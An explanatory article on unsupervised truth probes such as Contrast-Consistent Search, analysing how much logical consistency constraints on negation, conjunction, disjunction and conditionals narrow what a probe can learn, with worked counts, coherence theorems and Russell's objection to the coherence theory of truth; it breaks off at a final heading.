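# How far logical consistency constraints determine the credences a probe reads from a language model

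## What an unsupervised truth probe is and what consistency asks of it

An unsupervised truth probe is a small function that takes numbers from inside a language model as it processes a sentence and returns a value between 0 and 1. The value should track whether the model takes the sentence to be true. The probe's designer trains it without examples labelled true or false, relying instead on logical rules that truth values must follow. For example, a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Logic also has rules for "and", "or" and "if-then", and it is an open question how far these narrow down what the probe can end up measuring.

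### Probes with and without labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer uses the previous layer's numbers to compute a new list of numbers, called activations. Probing work usually takes one layer's activations at the last token of a text x and treats them as a vector φ(x).

A probe maps that vector to an answer about the text. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each entry by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers keep probes simple because a large, flexible function might compute the answer from unprocessed information in the activations. If a weighted sum succeeds, the model has probably already done most of the computation.

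Training such a probe is routine when labels are available. *DePass (2025)*, a paper on tracing model outputs back to internal components, trained one logistic regression per layer on truthful and untruthful prompts from two public datasets. Accuracy on held-out prompts often passed 90% in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models.

The labels used to train a supervised probe come from people, who can be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worry that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human mistakes, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may output errors the raters cannot detect. Labels from the same people would carry the same mistakes into the probe. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that researchers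 have no ground truth for what a model knows, only for what they themselves think they know. The paper uses "knows" as shorthand for the model's weights encoding information about the world. Better-informed labellers would not solve this problem. Suppose a model's activations encode the right answer to a chemistry question that every expert gets wrong. Training on the experts' labels would push the probe to score the right answer as false, or to track some feature closer to "what experts say".

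In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compare two ways around this problem. One is to train on easy questions, where people can check the labels, and hope the result carries over to hard ones. The other is to use no labels at all.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains only the probe and leaves the language model unchanged.

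The procedure starts from yes-no questions and turns each one into a contrast pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (written x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (written x−). One text is true and the other is false, and the procedure can be run without knowing which. Any two mutually exclusive answers can replace yes and no, so the pair for a film review might end in "positive" and "negative".

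The model processes both texts, and the researcher records φ(x+) and φ(x−). Two differences between these vectors stand out: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true while the other is false. The final word is a trap. A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text would be perfectly consistent and would answer "Yes" to everything. So CCS normalises the two groups separately, subtracting from each "Yes" vector the average μ+ of all the "Yes" vectors, and from each "No" vector the average μ− of all the "No" vectors:

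φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+  and  φ̃(x−) = φ(x−) − μ−

Both groups now have the same centre, which removes most of the information about the final word, though not necessarily all of it. The probe itself is

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

where θ is a vector of weights, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

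consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text about cats 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The two values should sum to 1, so the "Yes" text should have 0.8, and the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller value, 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. A probe that gives both texts 0.5 has a consistency loss of zero, although its output carries no information. Such a probe is very easy to reach, because setting θ and b to zero gives 0.5 for every text. Only the confidence loss, 0.5² = 0.25, makes its total loss higher than the first probe's.

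The confidence loss is also insufficient on its own. A probe that gave both texts 0.01 would have a confidence loss of only 0.0001, even though it rejects both answers to the same question. The consistency loss for that pair is much larger, at (0.01 − 0.99)², or about 0.96.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the original confidence term rewards values near 0 but not values near 1. A probe that had to give every text the same value would do best at 0.4, which is arbitrary. Their correction takes the minimum over p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and later work has also used it.

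To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). For the pair at 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, which is above one half, so the answer is "Yes" if high values mean "true". But the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If the two values are swapped, so that the "Yes" text has 0.2 and the "No" text 0.9, the loss is still 0.05 but the answer is reversed. Burns and colleagues scored both readings of the scale against the correct answers and reported the better one, so their evaluation used one bit of information from the labels.

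In an appendix they describe a way to avoid even that, if the model can also evaluate compound sentences. If two statements fall into opposite clusters, one is true and the other false. Whichever is true, joining them with "and" gives a falsehood and joining them with "or" gives a truth, so the cluster that contains the "and" sentence is the false one. They present this as possible in principle, and it is an early hint that connectives other than "not" carry information that negation lacks.

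Burns and colleagues expect the procedure to find truth because, they argue, few other features in a language model are likely to have this structure. The topic of a question, for example, is the same for both members of a contrast pair, so a probe that tracks only topic cannot give them opposite values. They also assume that the model computes something about the truth of the text and that a linear function can pick it out, but say it is not clear when these conditions hold.

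Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested how much the consistency loss contributes to CCS's accuracy by removing each loss term in turn. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets where CCS does well. On a dataset of statements about cities, full CCS reached 99% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 98%, and the consistency loss alone 70%. Accuracy did not recover when Schouten and Bloem altered the training to stop the consistency-only probes from collapsing to 0.5 everywhere, so that collapse alone does not seem to explain the gap.

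Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and the way researchers build contrast pairs often makes the true-false difference one of those directions. Without that pull, a probe can be consistent just by picking a direction along which the activations hardly vary. This is some reason to be cautious about adding more consistency terms, at least if we hope that those terms alone will select the true-false direction.

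### What CCS achieved

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, including T5 and GPT-J, and ten datasets that ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left T0 out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general lean towards one answer, averaged 67.2%. Logistic regression trained on labels, which they treated as a ceiling, averaged 83.7%.

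Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with absurdly wrong answers to other questions. Most models were unaffected. For UnifiedQA, however, the accuracy of the direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They report that an opening with correct answers had much the same effect, so the strangeness of the prompt may have caused the drop. The result therefore does not establish that the probe finds knowledge concealed by the output.

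The transfer results are perhaps better evidence that CCS finds something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. But a method with no consistency loss did nearly as well, averaging 70.1%. It takes the differences φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x−), finds the direction along which they vary most, and splits the examples at zero. This result fits Schouten and Bloem's later finding that the contrast pairs seem to matter more than the loss.

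CCS has performed unevenly since then. Schouten and Bloem tested it on nine datasets, using activations from either the last token or the one before it, and report average accuracies from 48%, no better than guessing, to 100%. On some datasets, the result depends heavily on the random starting point of training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models (2025)* compared CCS with a newer method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. CCS scored 67% against the newer method's 77% on school mathematics problems, and 63% against 91% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

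Canavan and colleagues found that neither CCS nor any other method they tried was reliable when the data contained features more prominent than truth, when nearly all the training examples had the same answer, or when some questions had no definite answer the model could give. All of these figures measure agreement with human labels, so there are no scores for questions people cannot answer, where a probe would be most useful.

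### From negation to "and", "or" and "if-then"

Burns and colleagues list additional consistency constraints among the straightforward improvements to CCS. Stating them takes a little vocabulary from logic. Consider two sentences:

A: Canberra is the capital of Australia.

B: Penguins can fly.

Each is an atomic proposition, or atom, meaning a sentence that one treats as having no logical parts. The words "not", "and", "or" and "if-then" build compounds out of atoms, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia and penguins can fly". A labeling is any assignment of true (1) or false (0) to a set of sentences, sensible or otherwise. A valuation is a labeling in which every compound has the value that the truth tables give it from its parts. For these two atoms there are four valuations, one in each row:

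| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row matches the facts. No row has A true, B false and "A and B" true, so that labeling is not a valuation. The "if-then" in the last column is weaker than the English one. It is false only when the first part is true and the second is false, so "if Canberra is not the capital of Australia, then penguins can fly" counts as true.

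A probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as a credence, or degree of belief. Credences are coherent when some probability distribution over the valuations would produce them. The credence in each sentence is then the total probability of the rows in which it is true. If the four rows have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, from top to bottom, the credences are 0.8 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for "A and B", 0.9 for "A or B" and 0.4 for "if A then B". A credence of 0.5 in "A and B" alongside 0.3 in B would be incoherent, because B is true in every row where "A and B" is true.

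The consistency loss in CCS penalises incoherence between a sentence and its negation, and the confidence loss pushes credences towards the 0s and 1s of a valuation. In a 2023 post for a small group of alignment researchers, Hänni proposed searching for a feature that is coherent under all the inference rules of a logical theory, with one version for truth values and another for probabilities. He offered the post as a framework and invited others to run experiments. He noted that, in practice, a language model may not interpret "if-then" as the logician intends. One remedy he suggested was to use only a curated set of sentences, such as "and" and "or" statements about the heights of famous buildings.

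Adding logical rules is attractive because each one is another condition that a rival feature would have to meet. Negation leaves room for more conditions, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no labeling of the questions is compatible with a perfect CCS loss. Yet they doubt that more consistency would solve the problem, because a capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may satisfy the same logical rules as the model's own. For values of exactly true and false, we can work out whether adding "and", "or" and "if-then" is enough, because the truth tables determine which labelings pass.

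## Counting the true/false labelings that pass the constraints

A set of m yes-no questions, each with a "Yes" text and a "No" text, has 2m texts. Without constraints, each text can be true or false, so there are 4^m labelings. Negation requires the two texts in a pair to have opposite values, so the value of the "Yes" text determines the value of the "No" text, and 2^m labelings remain. For five questions, the number falls from 1,024 to 32. From here on, a question's label means the value of its "Yes" text.

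CCS rules out none of these 2^m labelings. Each gives a different set of answers to the questions, and each can achieve zero loss.

### Negation alone

Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about this. Theorem 1 covers probes that output exactly 0 or 1. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be the correct answer, a coin toss, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Then the probe

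p(x+) = h(q)  and  p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

has a CCS loss of zero, and its answers are exactly h. The proof consists of putting these values into the loss:

consistency loss = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two values h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always 0. The averaged estimate is ½[h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))], which equals h(q). If h was chosen by coin tosses, the probe's answers are random, yet no probe can have a lower loss.

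A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so one might hope that the correct labeling has some advantage among realistic probes with values in between. Theorem 2 removes that hope. Start with any probe p, whatever its loss, and any labeling g that we would like it to produce. Wherever p's answer already agrees with g, leave the pair alone. Wherever it disagrees, replace both values in the pair by one minus themselves. Farquhar and colleagues write this as

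p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)],  where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

Here f(q) is p's answer to question q, 0 or 1. The expression a ⊕ b equals a when b is 0 and 1 − a when b is 1, so the square bracket is 1 on exactly the questions where p and g disagree. The theorem is that p′ has the same loss as p and gives the same answers as g.

The consistency loss is the square of p(x+) + p(x−) − 1. Replacing both values with one minus themselves changes the sign of this quantity but not its square. The replacement also only reorders the four numbers in the corrected confidence term, so their minimum stays the same. But the averaged estimate changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer. For example, a pair at 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays at 0.01 and the smallest of the four numbers stays at 0.1, while the averaged estimate drops from 0.85 to 0.15.

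With the original confidence term, this replacement would change the loss, from 0.2² to 0.1² in the example. But swapping the two values in the pair would still reverse the answer without changing the original loss. Both methods reverse the answer to every question except those with an estimate of exactly 0.5, where the reversed estimate is also 0.5.

The theorems prove that these probes exist as functions but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that any success CCS has must come from inductive biases, meaning whatever makes training settle on one solution when the loss allows many. They add that the theorems concern only the CCS loss, and that more specific consistency properties might overcome some of the problems, though they expect these to face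 other challenges. The rules for "and", "or" and "if-then" are natural candidates for such properties.

### Adding "and", "or" and "if-then"

For values of 0 and 1, we can write the truth tables as arithmetic. If v(A) is the value of sentence A, a valuation has to satisfy:

v(not A) = 1 − v(A)

v(A and B) = v(A) · v(B)

v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) − v(A) · v(B)

v(if A then B) = 1 − v(A) + v(A) · v(B)

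Each rule gives the value of a compound in terms of its parts, but no rule gives the value of an atom. A basic result of propositional logic is that any assignment of 0s and 1s to the atoms extends to all the compounds in exactly one way.

At least one such labeling exists because we can compute it from the values of the atoms. For "if (A and B) then C", we first work out "A and B", then the whole sentence. Every sentence is finite and its brackets allow only one way to take it apart, so the computation always ends with a value and never breaks a rule.

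There is at most one way, because two valuations that agree on every atom agree on every sentence. If they didn't, there would be a shortest sentence on which they disagreed. That sentence could not be an atom, so it would be built by a connective from shorter sentences, on which the valuations agree. The rule for the connective determines the truth value of the whole from the truth values of the parts, so the valuations would agree on the whole too, which is a contradiction.

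For someone designing a probe, this turns the question of how many solutions survive into a short calculation:

1. Count the questions. This is m.
2. Break the questions down into atoms and count the different ones. This is n.
3. Check that every atom is itself a question, and that the parts of every compound are questions too. A rule for "or" that compares a sentence with its immediate parts cannot do anything with "(A and B) or C" unless "A and B" also has a value.
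4. Negation leaves 2^m labelings, and the full set of rules leaves 2^n.

The last step assumes that the atoms are logically independent. Atoms related in meaning, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", would rule out some combinations of truth values.

The five questions are the two earlier atoms, A for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and B for "Penguins can fly", and three compounds.

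| Rules enforced | Sentences whose values are still free | Labelings left |
|---|---|---|
| Negation only | A, B, A and B, A or B, if A then B | 32 |
| Negation, "and" | A, B, A or B, if A then B | 16 |
| Negation, "and", "or" | A, B, if A then B | 8 |
| Negation, "and", "or", "if-then" | A, B | 4 |

Each new rule determines the value of one more compound from A and B, which halves the count. With values in the order of the top row, the four remaining labelings are 11111, 10010, 01011 and 00001. The correct one is 10010. The labeling 01011, on which Canberra is not the capital and penguins can fly, also satisfies every rule, although it gets both atoms wrong.

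The reduction is much larger with more atoms. Suppose the designer asks about 100 atoms and the conjunction of every pair. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so m is 5,050. The negation rule leaves 2^5050 labelings, a number with 1,521 digits. The rule for "and" cuts this to 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, keeping only one labeling in every 2^4950.

The rule removes an enormous number of labelings in which conjunctions disagree with their parts, but it gives no information about which of the 100 atoms are true. Each atom is true in exactly half of the surviving labelings, just as it was before we added the rule. Any particular set of values for ten of the atoms appears in one of every 1,024 surviving labelings, as it would if we chose the values by tossing ten coins.

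This also affects how one should score a probe. A random survivor gets 50% of the atoms right on average. If half of the atoms are true, it averages about 63% on the conjunctions, because about three-quarters of the conjunctions are false and each conjunction is false in three-quarters of the survivors. With 4,950 conjunctions and 100 atoms, overall accuracy would be about 62%, which could look like modest success. Accuracy on the atoms alone would be about 50%, which would show that the probe had learned nothing about them.

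Some of the wrong labelings that pass the constraints are nearly correct. One hundred are wrong about a single atom, and about 75 million are wrong about exactly five. If a group of experts has five mistaken beliefs among these 100 atoms and reasons correctly from them, its beliefs match one of those 75 million labelings. The truth tables therefore wouldn't help a designer separate the model's knowledge from expert opinion.

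Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) similarly argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that requiring a probe's credences to satisfy all the axioms of probability would exclude some features but would not come close to isolating truth. With true/false values and n independent atoms, 2^n labelings satisfy the constraints, and only one of them is correct.

### Why more connectives do not help

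Adding any number of other connectives that have truth tables, such as "neither A nor B" and "exactly one of A and B", would not narrow down the labels of the atoms. The extension result applies to these connectives too, because their rules only compute a compound's label from the labels of its parts.

"Not" and "and" are enough to express all the other connectives. "A or B" has the same truth table as "not (not A and not B)", and "if A then B" has the same one as "not (A and not B)". "Exactly one of A and B" is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", with the "or" rewritten as before. So a labeling that handles "not" and "and" correctly across all sentences determines what the value of every other compound should be.

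In the table above, the rule for "or" cut the count from 16 to 8 because "A or B" was already one of the five questions and could take either value until we enforced its rule. If we start instead with A, B and "A and B", the rules for "not" and "and" leave four labelings. Adding the question "A or B" without a rule raises the number to eight, and adding the rule brings it back to four. The rule removes only the freedom that the new question added. More compounds may still make a difference in practice, because a linear probe might be unable to fit some of the remaining labelings, but the count is no reason to expect this.

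*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) describes an unsupervised probe that judges a model's chains of reasoning. It keeps the negation rule from CCS and adds a rule that chains reaching the same answer should have the same value, and a consistency rule across groups of chains with different answers. Suppose a model produces 20 chains with four different answers. The negation rule leaves 2^20 labelings, or 1,048,576. Requiring agreement within each group leaves 2^4, or 16. If we also require exactly one of the four answers to be correct, four labelings remain, one for each answer. Choosing between those answers is what we wanted the probe to do, and that choice has to come from something in the activations, because the rules don't determine it.

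### Flipped labelings

Unlike negation, the connectives determine which end of a probe's scale means "true". When the question set includes "and", swapping true and false on every sentence usually breaks a rule.

Take a labeling that satisfies the rule for "and", so that v(A and B) = v(A) · v(B), and replace every value by one minus itself. The new labeling satisfies the rule only if

1 − v(A) · v(B) = (1 − v(A)) · (1 − v(B))

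If every value in a consistent labeling is flipped, the result still satisfies the constraint on "A and B" when A and B have the same value, but violates it when they differ. One conjunction of a true sentence with a false one is therefore enough to rule out the flipped labeling. The same is true of "A or B". For "if A then B", the flipped labeling violates the constraint when A and B have the same value. So if the questions include both "A and B" and "if A then B" for even one pair of atoms, flipping every value in a consistent labeling always makes it inconsistent.

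This is why the test that Burns and colleagues proposed uses sentences in opposite clusters. To apply it to a trained probe, the designer would find pairs of atoms where the probe gives one a value above 0.5 and the other a value below 0.5, then look at the values it gives to their conjunctions. If these are mostly low, high values mean "true", and if they are mostly high, high values mean "false". In either case, the designer can interpret the scale without any labels. A fairly even split would mean that neither interpretation satisfies the rule for "and", perhaps because the model does not evaluate the conjunctions or because the probe tracks something that does not behave like truth.

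But this test only compares a probe with its own mirror image. There is another way to be wrong about every atom, which is to invert the atoms and then work out the compounds again from their new values:

| Labeling | A | B | A and B | A or B | if A then B | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Every value flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | "and", "or" |
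| Atoms inverted, compounds recomputed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |

A probe with the labeling in the bottom row would assign 1 to "A and B" only when both atoms are actually false, and 1 to "A or B" whenever at least one of them is false. This behavior would be rather strange, and no single reversal of the scale produces it. It is less strange if the model represents a character who is wrong about every atomic fact but reasons correctly, since that character's beliefs would have exactly this pattern. The truth tables allow this labeling, but whether a linear probe could read it off depends on the activations.

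### Constant labelings

A designer would also like to exclude the labeling "every Yes is true", which gives 1 to every question. The negation constraint does not exclude it, and a probe can learn it if normalisation leaves some trace of the final word.

The constant labeling "every Yes is true" also passes the rules for "and", "or" and "if-then". All three give a true compound when both parts are true, so a question set made only of atoms and compounds built with these three words can't rule it out. In the five-question example, it is the survivor 11111. The opposite constant, "every Yes is false", passes the rules for "and" and "or", but any "if-then" question rules it out, because a conditional with two false parts is true.

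The constraints exclude the labeling "every Yes is true" only if at least one question contains a "not" of its own. For example, the set might include both "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is it the case that Canberra is not the capital of Australia?" This constant labeling assigns 1 to the Yes answers to both questions, but the rule for "not" requires the two values to differ. The contrast pairs cannot exclude this labeling because the two texts in a pair always answer the same question.

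Levinstein and Herrmann found something close to this failure in practice. They trained CCS probes on activations from LLaMA 30b, using contrast pairs of simple statements and their grammatical negations. The probes had low losses but were right little more often than chance. At the last layer, the loss was 0.009 and the accuracy was 55.2%. The average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one, even though only about half of the statements without a negation were true. The fourth-last layer gave much the same result. At the eighth-last layer, the averages were 0.389 and 0.601 and the accuracy was 50.2%, so that probe apparently tracked another feature unrelated to truth. They had normalised the two groups separately before getting these results. The figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which is more flexible than a linear probe and may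 be better at finding what normalisation leaves behind, but they report similar outcomes across the methods they tried.

A probe that detects the word "not" is harder to rule out than one that detects "Yes". It gives 1 to A and 0 to "not A", as the rule for "not" requires. It also gives 0 to "A and not B", as the rule for "and" requires when A gets 1 and "not B" gets 0. It breaks the rule for "or" on "A or not B", which should get 1 because A does, but gets 0 because it contains "not". A question set meant to exclude this feature therefore needs negated atoms inside disjunctions as well as on their own.

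The shortcut of looking for "not" in the sentence then fails, but the valuation that makes every atom true is still one of the 2^n that satisfy the constraints. A probe that gave 1 to every atom and the resulting value to every compound built from them would therefore pass.

### Russell's objection to the coherence theory of truth

The coherence theory of truth holds that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, the standard objection, that consistency cannot single out the truth, goes back to Bertrand Russell in 1907.

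In "The Monistic Theory of Truth" (in *Philosophical Essays*), Russell argues that false propositions could form a coherent whole, like a good novel, and sees no reason why it should be less coherent than the system of true propositions. It could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder", although William Stubbs, a historian and bishop, was not hanged. In the terms used here, the sentence about Stubbs is an atom, and any assignment that makes it true extends to a valuation. Russell's point also covers richer notions of coherence, such as how well the parts of a story support one another.

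The philosopher Harold Joachim, Russell's target, had anticipated the objection by arguing that only one system could make up a complete, organised experience. Russell answered that we can experience a false proposition too. We can picture the bishop on the gallows, just as we picture events in a novel, without believing they happened. If "experience" is to exclude such cases, it has to mean grasping particular truths, and the theory then depends on the notion of truth it was supposed to replace.

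Coherence theorists have also suggested that the true system is the most comprehensive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two systems could be equally large. The labelings are an example, since each of the 2^n that pass the constraints assigns a value to all m questions.

A better reply is that truth consists in coherence with a set of propositions that people actually believe, and nobody believes the set that has Stubbs hanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answers Russell's version of the objection. The encyclopedia also discusses a sharper version by Ralph Walker, who asked what makes it true that people believe one set and not another. If the answer is again coherence, an arbitrary set of propositions can include the claim that people believe it. If the answer is that people do believe it, the theory seems to admit a truth that consists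 in a fact. Defenders respond that there can be a fact about what people believe while the truth of any proposition, including one about beliefs, still consists in coherence.

Russell's opponents may not have held the theory he attacked. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, say they believe none of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held it. That matters for the history of philosophy, but the argument about coherent falsehoods holds either way.

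The coherence theorist's best reply is of little use to someone designing a probe. We have ways of finding out what people believe besides checking their beliefs for consistency, so we can say that nobody believes Stubbs was hanged. But the designer of a probe is still trying to find out which propositions the language model takes to be true. Choosing among the 2^n labelings that pass the constraints by which one the model believes would require the information the probe was supposed to provide.

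## Writing the constraints for credences between 0 and 1

Truth tables apply to values of exactly 0 and 1, but a trained probe outputs values such as 0.9 and 0.2. If we read these as credences, the condition to impose is coherence. For two atoms A and B, let w₁₁ be the probability that both are true, w₁₀ that only A is, w₀₁ that only B is, and w₀₀ that neither is. Coherent credences are then sums of these probabilities:

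c(A) = w₁₁ + w₁₀

c(B) = w₁₁ + w₀₁

c(A and B) = w₁₁

c(A or B) = w₁₁ + w₁₀ + w₀₁

c(if A then B) = w₁₁ + w₀₁ + w₀₀

The four probabilities sum to 1, so we can eliminate them and get rules that mention only credences:

c(not A) = 1 − c(A)

c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B)

c(if A then B) = 1 − c(A) + c(A and B)

These look like the arithmetic rules for truth values, except that c(A and B), the credence in "A and B", replaces the product v(A) · v(B). The truth values of two atoms determine the truth value of every compound of them, but no rule computes c(A and B) from c(A) and c(B). We therefore need c(A and B) as a third number to determine the credences in the other compounds. In general, a distribution over the 2^n valuations of n atoms has 2^n − 1 free numbers, and the credences in the atoms give only n of them.

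### Searching for a feature by its relations

Hänni's 2023 post gives a general recipe for turning such rules into a loss. He compares it to Ramsification, which defines the new terms in a scientific theory by choosing the meanings that make the theory's sentences as true as possible. Here the theory is a list of relations that truth should satisfy, and the candidate meanings are features of a language model's activations.

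The designer first writes down the relations, many of which are equations between the values of a few related sentences. For each equation, the loss term is the squared difference between the two sides. The rule for negation becomes [1 − c(A) − c(not A)]², which is the consistency term in CCS. The full loss is a weighted sum of such terms over all the relations and sentences. Before training, the designer should check whether some other feature, at least as natural for the model as truth, would also have a low loss, and if so add a relation that it violates. Hänni warns that adding relations may mean searching for something that does not exist inside the model.

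His version for truth values uses rules of inference. A labeling is consistent if it satisfies the rule for negation, gives 1 to the axioms of the logic, and never gives 1 to the premises of an inference and 0 to its conclusion. The only inference rule he needs for propositional logic is modus ponens, which takes us from A and "if A then B" to B. It is equivalent to saying that at least one of A, "if A then B" and "not B" is false, so he writes

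min{c(A), c(if A then B), 1 − c(B)} = 0

Hänni says he is unsure how to choose a principled formula for values between 0 and 1 unless they are probabilities. If we treat them as probabilities, the formula above can penalize a probe for uncertainty even when its credences are coherent. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to A, 0.9 to "if A then B" and 0.8 to B. These credences are coherent, since we can set w₁₁ = 0.8, w₁₀ = 0.1, w₀₁ = 0 and w₀₀ = 0.1. Yet the minimum is 0.2, and its square adds 0.04 to the loss.

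The corresponding condition on credences is an inequality:

c(B) ≥ c(A) + c(if A then B) − 1

The right-hand side equals c(A and B) by the rule for "if-then", and c(A and B) cannot exceed c(B). In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, so the probe satisfies the condition.

### The coherence theorem

For his probabilistic version, Hänni relies on a theorem that replaces the talk of distributions with three conditions on the credences themselves. For all sentences X and Y:

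1. If X is a tautology (true in every valuation), c(X) = 1.
2. If X is a contradiction (true in none), c(X) = 0.
3. c(X) = c(X and Y) + c(X and not Y).

The theorem most likely comes from a paper on probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They were mainly interested in self-reference, and showed that an expressive formal language can contain its own probability function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

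The three conditions are sufficient only if logically equivalent sentences also have the same credence. Joyce (2009) makes this assumption explicit in his statement of the probability axioms. For example, a probe could use one distribution for every conjunction starting with A and a different distribution for every conjunction starting with B. Appending "and Y" or "and not Y" to a sentence does not change how it starts, so the third condition holds. But the probe might give 0.1 to "A and B" and 0.3 to "B and A". This could easily happen with a language model, because the two sentences have different activations. A designer can guard against it by including some reordered pairs and adding [c(A and B) − c(B and A)]² to the loss.

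With that assumption, the proof is short when there are finitely many atoms. Take two atoms and any compound X built from them. Splitting X by A, and then splitting each part by B, gives

c(X) = c(X and A and B) + c(X and A and not B) + c(X and not A and B) + c(X and not A and not B)

Each term on the right corresponds to one valuation. If X is true in that valuation, X is redundant in the conjunction, so "X and A and not B", for example, is equivalent to "A and not B". If X is false there, the conjunction is a contradiction and has credence 0. So c(X) is the sum of the credences in the valuations where X is true. For a tautology, this sum covers all four valuations and equals 1, so the four credences form a probability distribution.

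Full coherence is a lot to expect of a language model, because the first condition requires a credence of 1 in every tautology, including those too long for the model to check with the computation it performs. *Uniform Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) studies how to assign probabilities to the outputs of programs that take too much computation to run, where the same difficulty arises. This difficulty is a reason to use short compounds when probing a model.

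### What coherence leaves open

Coherence places no restriction at all on the credences in logically independent atoms. To see this, choose any number between 0 and 1 for each atom. Then give each valuation a probability by multiplying together the chosen number for every atom that it makes true and one minus the chosen number for every atom that it makes false. With 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the probabilities are

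w₁₁ = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

w₁₀ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

w₀₁ = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

w₀₀ = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The weights on the four valuations sum to 1, and they give back c(A) = 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.9 and c(B) = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2. The same construction works for any number of atoms. If the chosen credences are a₁ to aₙ, the sum of the weights over all valuations factorises into (a₁ + 1 − a₁) × … × (aₙ + 1 − aₙ), which is 1. So every point of an n-dimensional cube satisfies the constraints on credences. The corners of the cube are the 2^n labelings of the atoms that satisfied the constraints on truth values.

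The credences in the atoms do restrict the credence in their conjunction. None of the four probabilities can be negative, and writing them in terms of credences gives

max{0, c(A) + c(B) − 1} ≤ c(A and B) ≤ min{c(A), c(B)}

If A has credence 0.9 and B has credence 0.2, the conjunction can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.2. The disjunction is 1.1 minus the conjunction, so it ranges from 0.9 to 1.0, and "if A then B" ranges from 0.2 to 0.3. The range for the conjunction is widest when both atoms are at 0.5, where anything from 0 to 0.5 is coherent. When each atom is at 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal and give the truth table for "and" again.

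We can picture these bounds by plotting c(A), c(B) and c(A and B) as the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of 1. The four valuations are the points (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The coherent triples are all the weighted averages of these points, and they form a tetrahedron. On each of its four faces, one of the valuations has probability zero. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, draw this tetrahedron for the sentences "it is warm", "it is rainy" and "it is warm and rainy".

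The tetrahedron fills one-sixth of the cube, so coherence excludes five-sixths of all possible triples. But the tetrahedron's vertical projection covers the whole square of possible values for A and B, so every pair of credences in A and B is coherent with at least one credence in the third sentence. A designer who trains a probe on these three sentences can therefore rule out most of the possible outputs without ruling out any pair of credences in A and B.

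### Choosing a loss
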